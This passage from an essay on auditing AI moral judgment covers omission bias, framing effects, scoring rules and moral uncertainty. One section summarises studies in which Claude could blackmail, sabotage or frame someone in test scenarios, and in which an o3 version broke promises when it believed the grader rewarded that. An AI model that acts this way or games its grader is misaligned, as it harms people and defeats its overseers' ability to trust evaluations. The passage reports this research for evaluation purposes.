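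The judge that prefers inaction is consistent in each situation, and whether it is wrong depends on the theory. A utilitarian would call it biased, because the roommate's need and the importance of the call are the same in both situations. A strict deontologist would defend inaction when acting means killing an innocent person, but not when acting breaks no rule. The models preferred inaction in both kinds of case. Under a theory closer to the Daoist *wu-wei*, which favours minimal intervention, inaction might be defensible more often. An auditor should therefore report a "no" bias as a fault in itself, and use the mixture standard to decide which cases of inaction are mistakes.

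### Later models

The models that Cheung and colleagues tested are now several generations old. *OMIT the Action*, from October 2026, repeats the test for omission bias on a larger set of 218 scenarios. In one scenario, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, the question is whether the driver will have a friend put the deer down. In the second, it is whether the driver will stop a friend who is about to do so. A model counts as biased if it answers "no" to both.

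The rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash (95% confidence interval 4 to 10%) to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B (48 to 62%). Gemini's low rate is less impressive because the model chose to intervene in both versions of 22.7% of the scenarios. Within each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate.

These figures don't measure the rate of omission bias in general. The researchers chose scenarios on which their philosophical personas disagreed, and the average rate was about 30% on those scenarios but 17% on a random sample from the full pool. More importantly, "no" means inaction in both versions, so the test uses only the first and third rows of the table above, where a judge that always says "no" gives the same answers as one that always prefers inaction.

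In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested how wording affects the answers of newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether the models agreed that a person should take an action or, in separate runs, that the person should not. Each model answered each version 30 times. If a model consistently accepts one statement and rejects the other, its two agreement rates add up to 100%. The last column shows how far each group's total was from 100%, calculated from unrounded figures.

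| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Departure from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | −54 points |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | −8 points |
| Four Chinese commercial models | 37% | 79% | +16 points |

The small models strongly tended to disagree with everything, much like the "no" bias. The US models look nearly consistent only because opposite errors cancel out. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The US models agreed that he should rob it in 40% of runs and that he should not in only 2%. In the medical dilemmas, commercial models as a group agreed with "should" 41% of the time and "should not" 93% of the time, which adds up to far more than 100%.

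Someone could consistently reject both statements by holding that an act is permissible but not required. This view doesn't seem to explain the results, because human coders found it in only one of 198 responses. The coders also found that simple agree-or-disagree scoring was misleading. It counted 102 of the responses as endorsing the act, but 39 of these did not endorse it, and 25 of those opposed it. The models had to state their decision before their reasons, and the two sometimes conflicted. An auditor should therefore have people read a sample of the full responses. When Elkins and Chun used GPT-4o-mini instead of people to code the responses, it never recorded one as uncertain or as a refusal.

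### Irrelevant details

People who ask for moral advice often mention irrelevant details. In a February 2026 study, Shaw and colleagues placed distractions before questions from three existing tests of moral judgment. The distractions were 30 short stories and 30 pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. An unpleasant story might describe a bad smell.

In ambiguous dilemmas, adding a story moved the probability of choosing an option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the better option by about 30 points. Little of that drop came from the unpleasantness, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones for every model. Tone mattered much more on a test about judging other people's behaviour.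 There, unpleasant stories raised the probability that Gemma 3 4B would call an act wrong by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 points compared with neutral stories.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help, and for two of them it made the effect larger. Most of the models were very small, and GPT-4.1, the only closed model in the study, was less affected than the others. A leading model from late 2026 may be even less affected, but an auditor can easily check this by adding a few such stories to the test.

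### When the judge has to act

A model may say one thing when asked for its opinion and do another when given a task. Shaw and colleagues cite several studies that found a gap between the values models state and those their actions express. If the AI under audit will act for people, the auditor needs to observe its actions as well as its advice.

In the main experiment in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, nine models each had to make a decision in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitored a chemical plant and could stop a leak without waiting for legal approval. In another, it could sell a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it could disclose a financial company's data policy or just send a link. Libert and colleagues measured four properties that a consistent judge should have whatever its values, without assuming a right answer to these dilemmas.

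| Property | What it tests | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether five paraphrases get the same verdict | 1 if the rate of acting is the same for all five, 0 if they are split as evenly as possible between always and never |
| Monotonicity | Whether the rate of acting moves in one direction as the stakes rise through five levels | Net change divided by total movement |
| Decisiveness | Whether the judge nearly always makes the same choice | 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the five levels, where p is the rate of acting |
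| Pareto viability | Whether the judge picks an option that everyone affected prefers and the authorities permit | 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct choices |

The researchers ran each model 100 times on every combination of paraphrase and stakes, for a total of 2,500 runs per job. To test Pareto viability, they added facts that settled the dilemma, such as a manager's permission to stop the leak, and ran each model another 1,000 times per job. The formulas for stability and monotonicity correct for chance variation.

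No model did well in all three jobs. In the worst case, paraphrasing moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of acting by 99 percentage points while the facts stayed the same. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. Good performance in one job didn't predict good performance in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.99 at the chemical plant and 0.21 at the financial company.

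Models generally responded sensibly to rising stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it took half the customer's monthly pension. The models had more trouble being decisive. At the financial company, six of the nine scored below 0.20 for decisiveness, which usually means a model acted in about 28% to 72% of runs.

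Low decisiveness doesn't necessarily mean that a model answers at random, because the formula averages over the paraphrases first. Suppose a model always acts under three of five paraphrases and never acts under the other two. It is completely predictable under each wording, but its average rate of acting is 60%, so its decisiveness is 1 − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04. Its stability is also close to zero, so sensitivity to wording lowers two of the four scores.

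A rate near 50% isn't always a fault either. If the answer key comes from a moral parliament that decides by lottery, a judge that splits its answers in proportion to the votes is doing what the parliament does. Pareto viability is easier to interpret, because few theories would rule out an option that everyone affected prefers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.43 on it at the financial company, meaning it chose correctly about 72% of the time. It kept disclosing details even after the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

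### Whether the verdicts form a ranking

If a judge rates cruelty as worse than disloyalty and disloyalty as worse than disrespect, it should also rate cruelty as worse than disrespect. This property is called transitivity, and without it no ranking of the wrongs can represent the judge's verdicts.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models on short descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the models had to say which wrong was worse. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in total. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each option as the first word of its answer, rather than sampling answers.

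In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices the model made more often than not formed a consistent ranking. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 choices, only about 0.24% of the possible patterns (5,040 of 2,097,152) would form a ranking. But in just 8 sets, the model followed its ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair, and 6 of those sets were GPT-5.2's. The researchers also tested whether a model might be drawing on several rankings at random, as a judge unsure between theories might, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

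In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two descriptions changed either the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. This is a serious problem because a judge with no moral views can pass a test of transitivity. If the test always lists the seven principles in the same order, a judge that always picks the first option produces a perfect ranking, and reversing the order reverses that ranking. In one of Grok's sets, the ranking reversed almost completely.

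Averaging each model's 12 sets hid much of this. Four of the five models then had consistent rankings that were very similar to one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the test for a mixture of rankings in all 12 sets but passed it on the averages.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 20% | Circular |
| Reversed order | 30% | 30% | 90% | Circular |
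| Average | 60% | 60% | 55% | A, B, C |

All the models answered without reasoning first, so they might do better with time to deliberate. Circular verdicts aren't always errors, since My Favourite Option and some moral parliaments produce them from definite credences. An auditor who uses one of those rules for the answer key can't fault the judge for circularity alone, but a verdict that depends on which option comes first is a fault under any rule.

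### Too little indecision

An AI judge can also give consistent answers when the case seems to call for doubt. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model made the same 14 choices 60 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of an earlier study of people.

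On average, 17.31% of people's choices went against the majority. For the eight models with published figures, the share ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The comparison is limited because the human figure measures disagreement between people, while the models' figures measure how often one model disagrees with itself. A person who answered the same questions 60 times might be just as consistent as Llama.

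*Who gets the kidney?* provides better evidence from a version in which the models could choose to flip a coin. People often take such an option, but the models rarely did. Hosseini suggests in Fetzer (2026) that people may express indecision to avoid responsibility for the choice. If so, some human indecision is reluctance rather than moral doubt, and a model that is less indecisive than people isn't necessarily overconfident.

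A consistent verdict is useful to an auditor even if it is wrong. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer, while most people favoured the one with more. An auditor can score that preference against a mixture of ethical theories. But if the test offers only two options, the auditor can't tell whether the AI is sure or would have called the case a tie, so the test should also allow a tie.

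### What to record

For each case, the auditor should record how often the judge chose each option and the sampling error of that frequency. The auditor should record refusals separately. When a model declined to answer, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* asked again and told it to choose one of the options. An auditor who does this should still record the first refusal, since that is what a user would have seen.

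If a judge chooses an option with frequency p in n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 70 out of 100, that is 4.6 percentage points. But the formula is right only if all the runs use the same wording, or if the wording makes no difference. Suppose the 100 runs use five wordings, 20 runs each, with these results for a case about whether to kill one person to save five.

| Option | Frequency under each wording | Overall frequency | Error if wording is ignored | Error allowing for wording |
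|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 100%, 95%, 90%, 40%, 25% | 70% | 4.6 points | 15.6 points |
| Kill | 0%, 5%, 5%, 50%, 65% | 25% | 4.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Call it a tie | 0%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 10% | 5% | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

The last column treats each wording as one observation and divides the standard deviation of the five frequencies by √5. With only five wordings, the 95% confidence interval for how often the judge refrains runs from about 27% to 100%, so the auditor can't be sure that the judge usually refrains.

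More runs of the same five wordings would hardly help, because no number of runs would bring the error below 15 points. Spreading the 100 runs over 50 wordings would reduce it to about 6 points, if the new wordings vary as much as the old ones. Someone has to check that every wording keeps the morally relevant facts the same, and half the runs under each wording should reverse the order of the options. The auditor should keep the results for each wording as well as the overall frequency, because the overall frequency is 70% both for a judge that always refrains under seven wordings in ten and never under the other three, and for a judge that refrains in 70% of runs under every wording.

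## Scoring the answers and testing how far the score depends on the settings

The auditor now has an answer key and a record of how often the AI chose each option in each case. A scoring rule turns these into a number. Two reasonable rules can rank the same two AIs in opposite orders, and a small change to the key can turn a poor score into a perfect one, so the auditor also has to test how much the score depends on these settings.

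### Three scores

The simplest score is agreement, which is how often the AI chose the option that the key ranks first, averaged over the cases. All mistakes count equally, so a wrong answer in a near-tie lowers the score as much as one with 50 lives at stake.

An auditor who wants bigger mistakes to cost more can measure the expected choiceworthiness lost. In each case, this is

EC(best option) − [p(A) × EC(A) + p(B) × EC(B) + …]

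where p(A) is the frequency with which the AI chose option A. This score needs theories with a common scale, and one enormous case can outweigh a thousand ordinary ones. The auditor could divide each case's loss by the gap between its best and worst options, so that every case counts equally. But with only two options, a wrong answer then always costs exactly 1, which is agreement again.

If the key is a moral parliament's lottery, there is no single best option to compare with. The auditor can instead measure the distance between the AI's answer frequencies and the lottery's chances:

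½ × (|p(A) − q(A)| + |p(B) − q(B)| + …)

Here q(A) is the lottery's chance of picking A. The distance is 0 if the frequencies match the lottery exactly and 1 if they don't overlap. A judge scores well if its answers are split on questions where the theories disagree.

The judge from the previous section refrained from killing one person to save five in 70% of runs, killed in 25% and called the case a tie in 5%. Suppose refraining is 1.6 units better than killing according to the mixture, and the lottery gives refraining a 40% chance. Both figures follow from a credence of 0.4 in deontology, on the scale used in the worked audit below. The judge's agreement is 0.70. If a tie counts as halfway between the options, the judge loses 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.44 units. Its distance from the lottery is ½ × (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.05) = 0.35.

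### Distance in practice

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used a distance score to compare language models' moral judgments with people's. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments from other users. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then took the difference between the model's and the people's shares of "acceptable" verdicts. The average difference was 0.25 for the best single models and 0.22 for a panel of models. Where people were almost evenly split, it rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel.

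Russo and colleagues conclude that models match human judgment only when people largely agree. In divided cases, the models often settled on one answer, usually "acceptable". But part of the pattern comes from the score itself. A judge that always sides with the majority is 0.05 away when 95% of people agree and 0.45 away when 55% do.

That judge would get full marks for agreement. For this reason, Dickerson and colleagues reported both kinds of comparison in their kidney study. Most models favoured the younger patient and the lighter drinker, as most people did, but the models' answers were much less divided than people's.

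Researchers can also express a divided answer key as probabilities. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) tested whether models could detect moral values such as care or loyalty in short texts. Because the annotators disagreed, they used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct. They say that earlier work using a strict majority vote found language models superior to people, while a study that accepted any label chosen by at least one annotator found that the models missed more than expected.

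Their method suits questions with a true answer that annotators sometimes miss. It would suit a mixture of ethical theories less well, because it measures each annotator's reliability largely by agreement with the others. It would reduce the influence of a deontologist who was regularly outnumbered, just as it would for a careless annotator.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this audit are illustrative. A judge always refuses to kill one person to save n others, and the test has three cases, with n = 2, 5 and 50. Utilitarianism scores killing at n − 1, the net number of lives saved. Deontology, which has credence d, scores killing at −K, so K is the number of deaths that would be as bad as breaking the ban. Both theories score refraining at 0. The mixture therefore favours killing when

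(1 − d)(n − 1) > dK

The table shows the correct answer and its lead under three settings, followed by the judge's scores.

| Settings | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 50 | Agreement | Units lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.4, K = 10 | Refrain, by 3.4 | Refrain, by 1.6 | Kill, by 25.4 | 2 of 3 | 25.4 |
| d = 0.2, K = 10 | Refrain, by 1.2 | Kill, by 1.2 | Kill, by 37.2 | 1 of 3 | 38.4 |
| d = 0.4, K = 80 | Refrain, by 31.4 | Refrain, by 29.6 | Refrain, by 2.6 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

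The judge gives the same three answers each time. An auditor using the second row could report that the judge is usually wrong and that its errors always favour inaction, which looks like omission bias, while one using the third row would find nothing wrong.

The choice of score can also change which judge ranks higher. Under the settings in the first row, a judge that always kills would agree with the key in one case and lose 3.4 + 1.6 = 5 units in the other two. The judge that always refuses agrees in two cases but loses 25.4 units. An auditor who picked the score after seeing the answers could therefore make either judge come out ahead.

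### The credence at which a verdict flips

For each case, the auditor can work out how much credence in deontology it would take to change the correct answer. Setting the two sides of the inequality equal gives n − 1 = d(n − 1 + K), so the verdict flips at

d* = (n − 1) / (n − 1 + K)

The mixture favours killing below the flip credence, d*, and refraining above it. With K = 10, d* is 1/11 (0.09) for n = 2, 4/14 (0.29) for n = 5, and 49/59 (0.83) for n = 50.

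This shows how secure each answer is. With d = 0.4 and K = 10, the verdict on the case with 50 lives holds unless the credence in deontology more than doubles. With K = 80, the flip credence for that case is 0.38, so the judge's perfect score in the third row depends on a difference of 0.02, and few auditors could defend a credence of 0.40 over one of 0.37.

The same method works with more than two theories if changing one theory's credence leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. If that theory favours refraining by a units and the others favour killing by b units on average, the verdict flips when that theory's credence reaches b/(a + b).

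Context-dependent weights can reverse a verdict by moving a credence past its flip point. The reliability factor from *Accounting for Context* raised deontology's credence from 0.4 to about 0.87. If the same factor were applied to both options here, deontology's credence would pass 0.83, the flip credence with 50 lives at stake. Refraining would then win by 2.3 units, although the published credences haven't changed. An auditor who allows such factors needs to fix them in advance as well.

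### When the stakes cancel out

If the auditor has no value for K, they may normalise each case separately. With two options, equalising the range makes the gap between their scores 1 for every theory that isn't indifferent. Equalising the variance has the same effect on the result, because the standard deviation of two scores is half the gap between them, so dividing by it makes every such gap 2.

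The condition for killing is then 1 − d > d, or d < 0.5. It no longer depends on n or K, and with two theories the mixture always follows the more probable one. With d = 0.4, the correct answer is to kill in all three cases, so the judge that always refuses scores zero on agreement.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* preserves some of the differences in stakes between situations by averaging each theory's variance over all the situations an agent meets. In this audit, that makes breaking the ban as bad as the root mean square of the utilitarian gaps, which is √((1² + 4² + 49²)/3), or about 28 deaths. The original value of K does not affect this result. The table compares the flip credences under each approach.

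| Scale | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 10 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| K = 80 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Variance averaged over the three cases | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Each case normalised separately | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With d = 0.4, averaging the variance over the test gives the same three answers as K = 10. But the exchange rate of 28 depends on which cases were chosen. Replacing the 50 with 500 would raise it to about 288.

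### One parliament, two keys

Suppose a moral parliament has 60 delegates who oppose killing one person to save five and 40 who favour it. Refraining has a 60% chance of winning the lottery used in proportional chances voting, and it wins outright under plurality voting. The table shows three judges' scores against both versions of the answer key.

| Judge | Agreement with the plurality | Distance from the lottery | Expected agreement with one draw from the lottery |
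|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 100% | 0.4 | 60% |
| Refuses in 60% of runs | 60% | 0 | 52% |
| Always kills | 0% | 0.6 | 40% |

The judge that always refuses is perfect on the plurality key but 0.4 away from the lottery, while the judge that divides its answers is perfect on the lottery key but wrong in 40% of runs on the plurality key. An auditor can't avoid choosing between the keys by drawing one winner from the lottery and using it as the answer, because that test no longer rewards matching the lottery. The last column shows that a judge does best on it by always refusing.

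Nash bargaining can give the same lottery key as the voting rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that it does when two theories disagree about two options and the disagreement point is the worst score on each theory. If x is the chance of refraining, deontology's gain is proportional to x and utilitarianism's to 1 − x. Nash bargaining then maximises x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, which is largest at x = 0.6.

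For an AI that gives advice, the plurality key is usually the better choice. Newberry and Ord propose the lottery partly to stop a majority from ignoring everyone else, but imaginary delegates who expect a lottery still have a reason to compromise, even if the option with the most votes actually wins. A judge that matches the lottery would give opposite advice to people with identical dilemmas. It would score only 0.04 out of 1 on the measure of decisiveness that Libert and colleagues use. The lottery key makes more sense when the weights are shares of a population and the AI's job is to represent the range of opinion in it.

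The auditor should calculate the distance separately for each wording. Suppose a judge always refuses under six of ten wordings and always kills under the other four. Its overall frequencies match the lottery's 60/40 split, but it is reacting to the phrasing rather than representing moral disagreement. The distances for the individual wordings average 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

### Scoring only the verdicts that hold

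Research on algorithmic fairness has a similar problem. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows that the same model can get very different fairness scores depending on how it is evaluated, which lets a developer pick a flattering evaluation. Its remedy is to compute the score under every reasonable combination of evaluation choices, a method called multiverse analysis. Its case study is a system that predicts who has public health insurance.

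For a mixture standard, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Before collecting any answers, publish the range of theories, exchange rates, aggregation rules and weights that the audit will cover.
2. Work out the correct answer to each case under every combination in that range.
3. Report the share of cases in which the correct answer never changes.
4. Call a verdict an error only in those cases, and only if sampling error can't explain it.
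5. Report the remaining cases as contested, with the judge's answer frequencies but no mark.

Suppose the auditor of the judge that always refuses declares ranges of 0.2 to 0.4 for d and 5 to 50 for K. Raising either number lowers the score for killing, so the auditor needs to check only the two lowest values together and the two highest values together. With d = 0.2 and K = 5, refraining scores 0.2 units higher than killing when n = 2, so it scores higher throughout the range. With d = 0.4 and K = 50, killing scores 9.4 units higher when n = 50, so it also scores higher throughout the range. When n = 5, which option scores higher depends on the values chosen within the range.

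| Settings covered | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 50 | Cases scored | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness only | Refrain | Contested | Kill | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Also normalising each case separately | Contested | Contested | Kill | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| Also a version of deontology with an absolute ban | Contested | Contested | Contested | 0 of 3 | None possible |

The error rate among scored cases rises from 50% to 100% when the auditor adds a second way of setting the scale, even though the judge's answers don't change. The error rate therefore can't be interpreted without the share of cases scored. The auditor can also report how much an error loses across the range. In the top row, refusing to save 50 people loses between 9.4 and 38.2 units.

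The bottom row shows how much depends on the range. An absolute ban has no finite K, so any credence in it decides all three cases, and nobody can fault the judge for refusing. Leaving out the ban makes scoring possible but excludes a view that some philosophers hold. The auditor should decide openly whether to include it, before seeing the answers. Inviting critics to propose settings would also help, but they should have to defend their proposals, because anyone can make a case contested by adding an extreme view.

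### Why not average over the settings?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studies how the software around a language model affects its safety scores, repeats its main comparison under 18 planned combinations of choices about which tests, models and unreadable answers to include. It reports the median and spread of the results and keeps these combinations separate from 384 exploratory ones. A moral audit should also separate planned combinations from exploratory ones.

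A median makes sense when the choices are technical and the question is whether they matter. With a moral key, averaging over the settings amounts to choosing another set of weights. When n = 5, about 11% of the declared range favours killing if we space the values of K evenly between 5 and 50. The share rises to about 28% if we space them by equal ratios, so that going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 25 to 50. An auditor who awarded partial credit in proportion to these shares would also need to defend a weighting over exchange rates.

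Requiring the result to hold at every declared setting removes the need for weighting, but the range of settings still has to be chosen. It also makes the audit closer to a test of whether a verdict is reasonable, since the audit criticizes an answer only if no declared setting supports it. Snoswell and colleagues found that only 10 of the 69 papers in their survey evaluated verdicts in that way.

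### The cost of leaving cases out

The drawback is that contested cases go unscored, and there may be many. With d between 0.2 and 0.4 and K between 5 and 50, every case from n = 3 to n = 34 is contested under expected choiceworthiness alone. The remaining cases may be so easy that every leading model passes, in which case the audit can't distinguish between them.

Advice also matters most in these cases. Russo and colleagues point out that people presumably rely on moral advice mainly in grey areas, since they already know that stealing sweets from a toddler is wrong. An AI could answer all the contested cases in a way that suits its developer without lowering its score.

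The auditor can still check contested cases for faults that don't depend on the key. For example, Cheung and colleagues found a tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded, which is a fault under every setting. The auditor can also publish the pattern of the AI's answers, such as refusing in 95% of contested cases, without calling it a mistake. Readers can then use the flip credences to see which of those refusals they would reject, given their own credence in deontology.

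### Tuning to the key

Once an answer key is public, a developer can train a model to match it by writing thousands of similar test cases, labeling them with the published theories, scale and weights, and rewarding the model for the right answers. This training need not be expensive. Dickerson and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small set of human decisions often brought models closer to people's choices and made them express more indecision, so a developer could probably tune a model for agreement or for distance.

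Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic ran a close equivalent of this experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Claude, the company's model, in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Without additional training, its rate of misconduct was 22%. Training on similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate to 15%, and to about 3% when the responses also contained ethical reasoning. A larger training set of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

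However, training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test result by as much and led to better results on a broader assessment. A high score on a published key could likewise come from real improvement or from practice on similar questions, and only testing with different questions can show which.

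In the worked audit, with d = 0.4 and K = 10, the key's answer is to refuse when n is 2 or 5 and to kill when n is 50. A model could learn those three published answers and still switch from refusing to killing at any number between 5 and 50. The mixture switches between 7 and 8, so the auditor can test the model on unpublished cases where n is 7, 8, 20 and 40. The auditor should also change the story, for example from a trolley to a shortage of medicine, while keeping each theory's scores the same. A model that has only learned the published cases should do noticeably worse on the new ones.

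Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used fixed cases, which newer models may have seen in training. Russo and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by having a language model rewrite each Reddit post. They asked the model three times whether the result seemed to come from the original forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified as coming from there. This removes the forum's style, but a model could still remember the events in a particular post.

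Testing on new cases won't reveal that a developer trained the model on the whole formula, because the model would then apply the mixture correctly to any case the formula covers. It might do so because of the facts of the case or because it expects the grader to reward that answer. Its answers would be the same either way until it came to believe that the grader wanted something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and what its developer prefers. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which the two preferences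 are reversed. In a task that required breaking a promise to succeed, the first copy broke it 87% of the time and the second 9%. For a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

An auditor could adapt this by training one copy to believe that the grader favours deontology and developers favour utilitarianism, and another to believe the opposite. If the copies then disagreed about killing one person to save five, each siding with the theory it believed the grader favoured, the original model's score would be weak evidence of how it judges when it expects no grader. Stating the grader's preference in the question would be less reliable, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised such statements as a test. Training the copies requires permission to fine-tune the model, so an outside auditor of a closed system would need the developer's help.

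Keeping the whole key secret would make tuning harder but would also prevent anyone from contesting the weights. A compromise is to publish the theories, the range of settings and a few sample cases in advance, release the full set of cases after scoring, and write new ones for the next audit. Developers should also avoid training directly on the score. Libert and colleagues advise against using even their own measures, which assume almost no moral theory, as a training reward, because a model might learn that the easiest way to be consistent is to follow rigid rules.

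## Whether a mixture assumes less moral theory than a single theory does

An auditor who combines several ethical theories doesn't have to decide which one is true, so the mixture seems to assume less than an answer key built from utilitarianism alone. The auditor still has to choose the theories, a scale, an aggregation rule and the weights, and critics can object to each choice on moral grounds.

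### What a mixture protects against

A single-theory key is a mixture too, with a credence of 1 in one theory and 0 in the others. Few people are that certain. Suppose an auditor has a credence of 0.40 in utilitarianism, 0.35 in deontology and 0.25 in virtue ethics. If this auditor builds a purely utilitarian key, they should think it probably rests on a false theory.

Suppose the test has 100 cases with two options each. All three theories agree in 40 cases. In the other 60, one theory disagrees with the other two, and each theory is the odd one out 20 times. For simplicity, the mixture picks the option with more credence behind it. The table shows how many answers in each key are right, depending on which theory is true.

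| True theory | Utilitarian key | Deontological key | Virtue-ethical key | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 100 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Deontology | 60 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Virtue ethics | 60 | 60 | 100 | 80 |

A single-theory key is right in all 100 cases if the auditor picked the true theory and in 60 otherwise, while the mixture is right in 80 whichever of the three theories is true. Given the auditor's credences, the utilitarian key has an expected 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 right answers, and the other two single-theory keys have 74 and 70. The mixture is therefore safer and has a higher expected score, but none of these figures holds if the true theory isn't one of the three.

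A mixture can also take account of stakes, which this simple version ignores. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, imagines a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a device that could deflect it for $1 million. We should obviously build the device, even though we will almost certainly not need it. Sepielli thinks similar reasoning may apply to moral claims, so that a modest chance that killing animals for food is gravely wrong could be reason enough to avoid it. Under a single-theory key, the theories the auditor rejected have no influence, however high the stakes would be if they were true.

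Finally, a mixture makes its assumptions explicit. When researchers take their answer key from crowd workers, nobody can tell which moral views produced a given answer. Researchers who build a mixture have to write down its weights and exchange rates, and a critic can change one and recompute the score. This is an advantage over unstated standards, but not over an openly utilitarian key, which also states its main assumption.

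### The moral choices inside the method

The case against the mixture is that building it requires a moral choice at every step. Leaving particularism off the list of theories treats it as certainly false. Setting a finite exchange rate between deaths and a broken prohibition implies that preventing enough deaths could justify breaking the prohibition, which an absolutist denies. Some aggregation rules let a less probable theory prevail when the stakes are higher under that theory, and people can disagree on moral grounds about whether a rule should allow this. The weights express a judgment about how good the arguments for each theory are.

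Sepielli argues that an auditor who normalises the theories with a statistical formula still has to make one of these choices. Two people with the same credences in the same theories may reach different conclusions about what to do if one equalises the theories' ranges and the other equalises their variances. Yet the choice of formula seems irrelevant to what anyone ought to do.

He would rather base the comparison on what a person already believes. He imagines a student who learns about factory farming and starts to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. The student concludes that factory farming might be terrible, not that cruelty to humans might be minor. Cruelty to humans is therefore equally bad in the student's old view and the new one, which gives the two views a common scale. Using a scale like this requires no new moral assumption. Few auditors will have an equally natural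 way to compare utilitarianism with Kantian ethics.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, observes that the dominant approaches to moral uncertainty have an almost exclusively consequentialist flavour. They aggregate theories by multiplying values by probabilities, and a Kantian theory doesn't naturally provide finite degrees of wrongness to multiply. Deontologists who reject absolute prohibitions can assign such numbers, but Tarsney thinks they give up most of what made their theory distinctive.

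The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the link between expected utility and consequentialism as loose. The utility numbers can represent the strength of any kind of reason, including reasons that depend on who is acting. Some consequentialists also have grounds for rejecting the formula, for example because they favour more caution about risk. So calling expected choiceworthiness a consequentialist rule seems too strong. But it requires numbers from every theory, and consequentialists can usually supply them more easily than their rivals.

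### A rule that assumes less

Tarsney argues that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option, a rule that deontologists can use without such numbers. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the second can pay $2, so the second dominates the first.

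In his main example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house. On an absolutist view of promises, keeping a binding promise is better than anything else at stake, and breaking one is worse than anything else.

| Option | Made a binding promise | Made no binding promise |
|---|---|---|
| Help Petunia paint | Best possible | 5 |
| Go to the game | Worst possible | 20 |

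If there is a 50% chance that the promise is binding, helping is certain to score at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of doing so. Both options have a 50% chance of scoring at least 20, but only helping can get the highest score. Helping therefore dominates, as it does at any higher probability. At 40%, the game has a 60% chance of scoring at least 20 and helping has only a 40% chance, so neither dominates.

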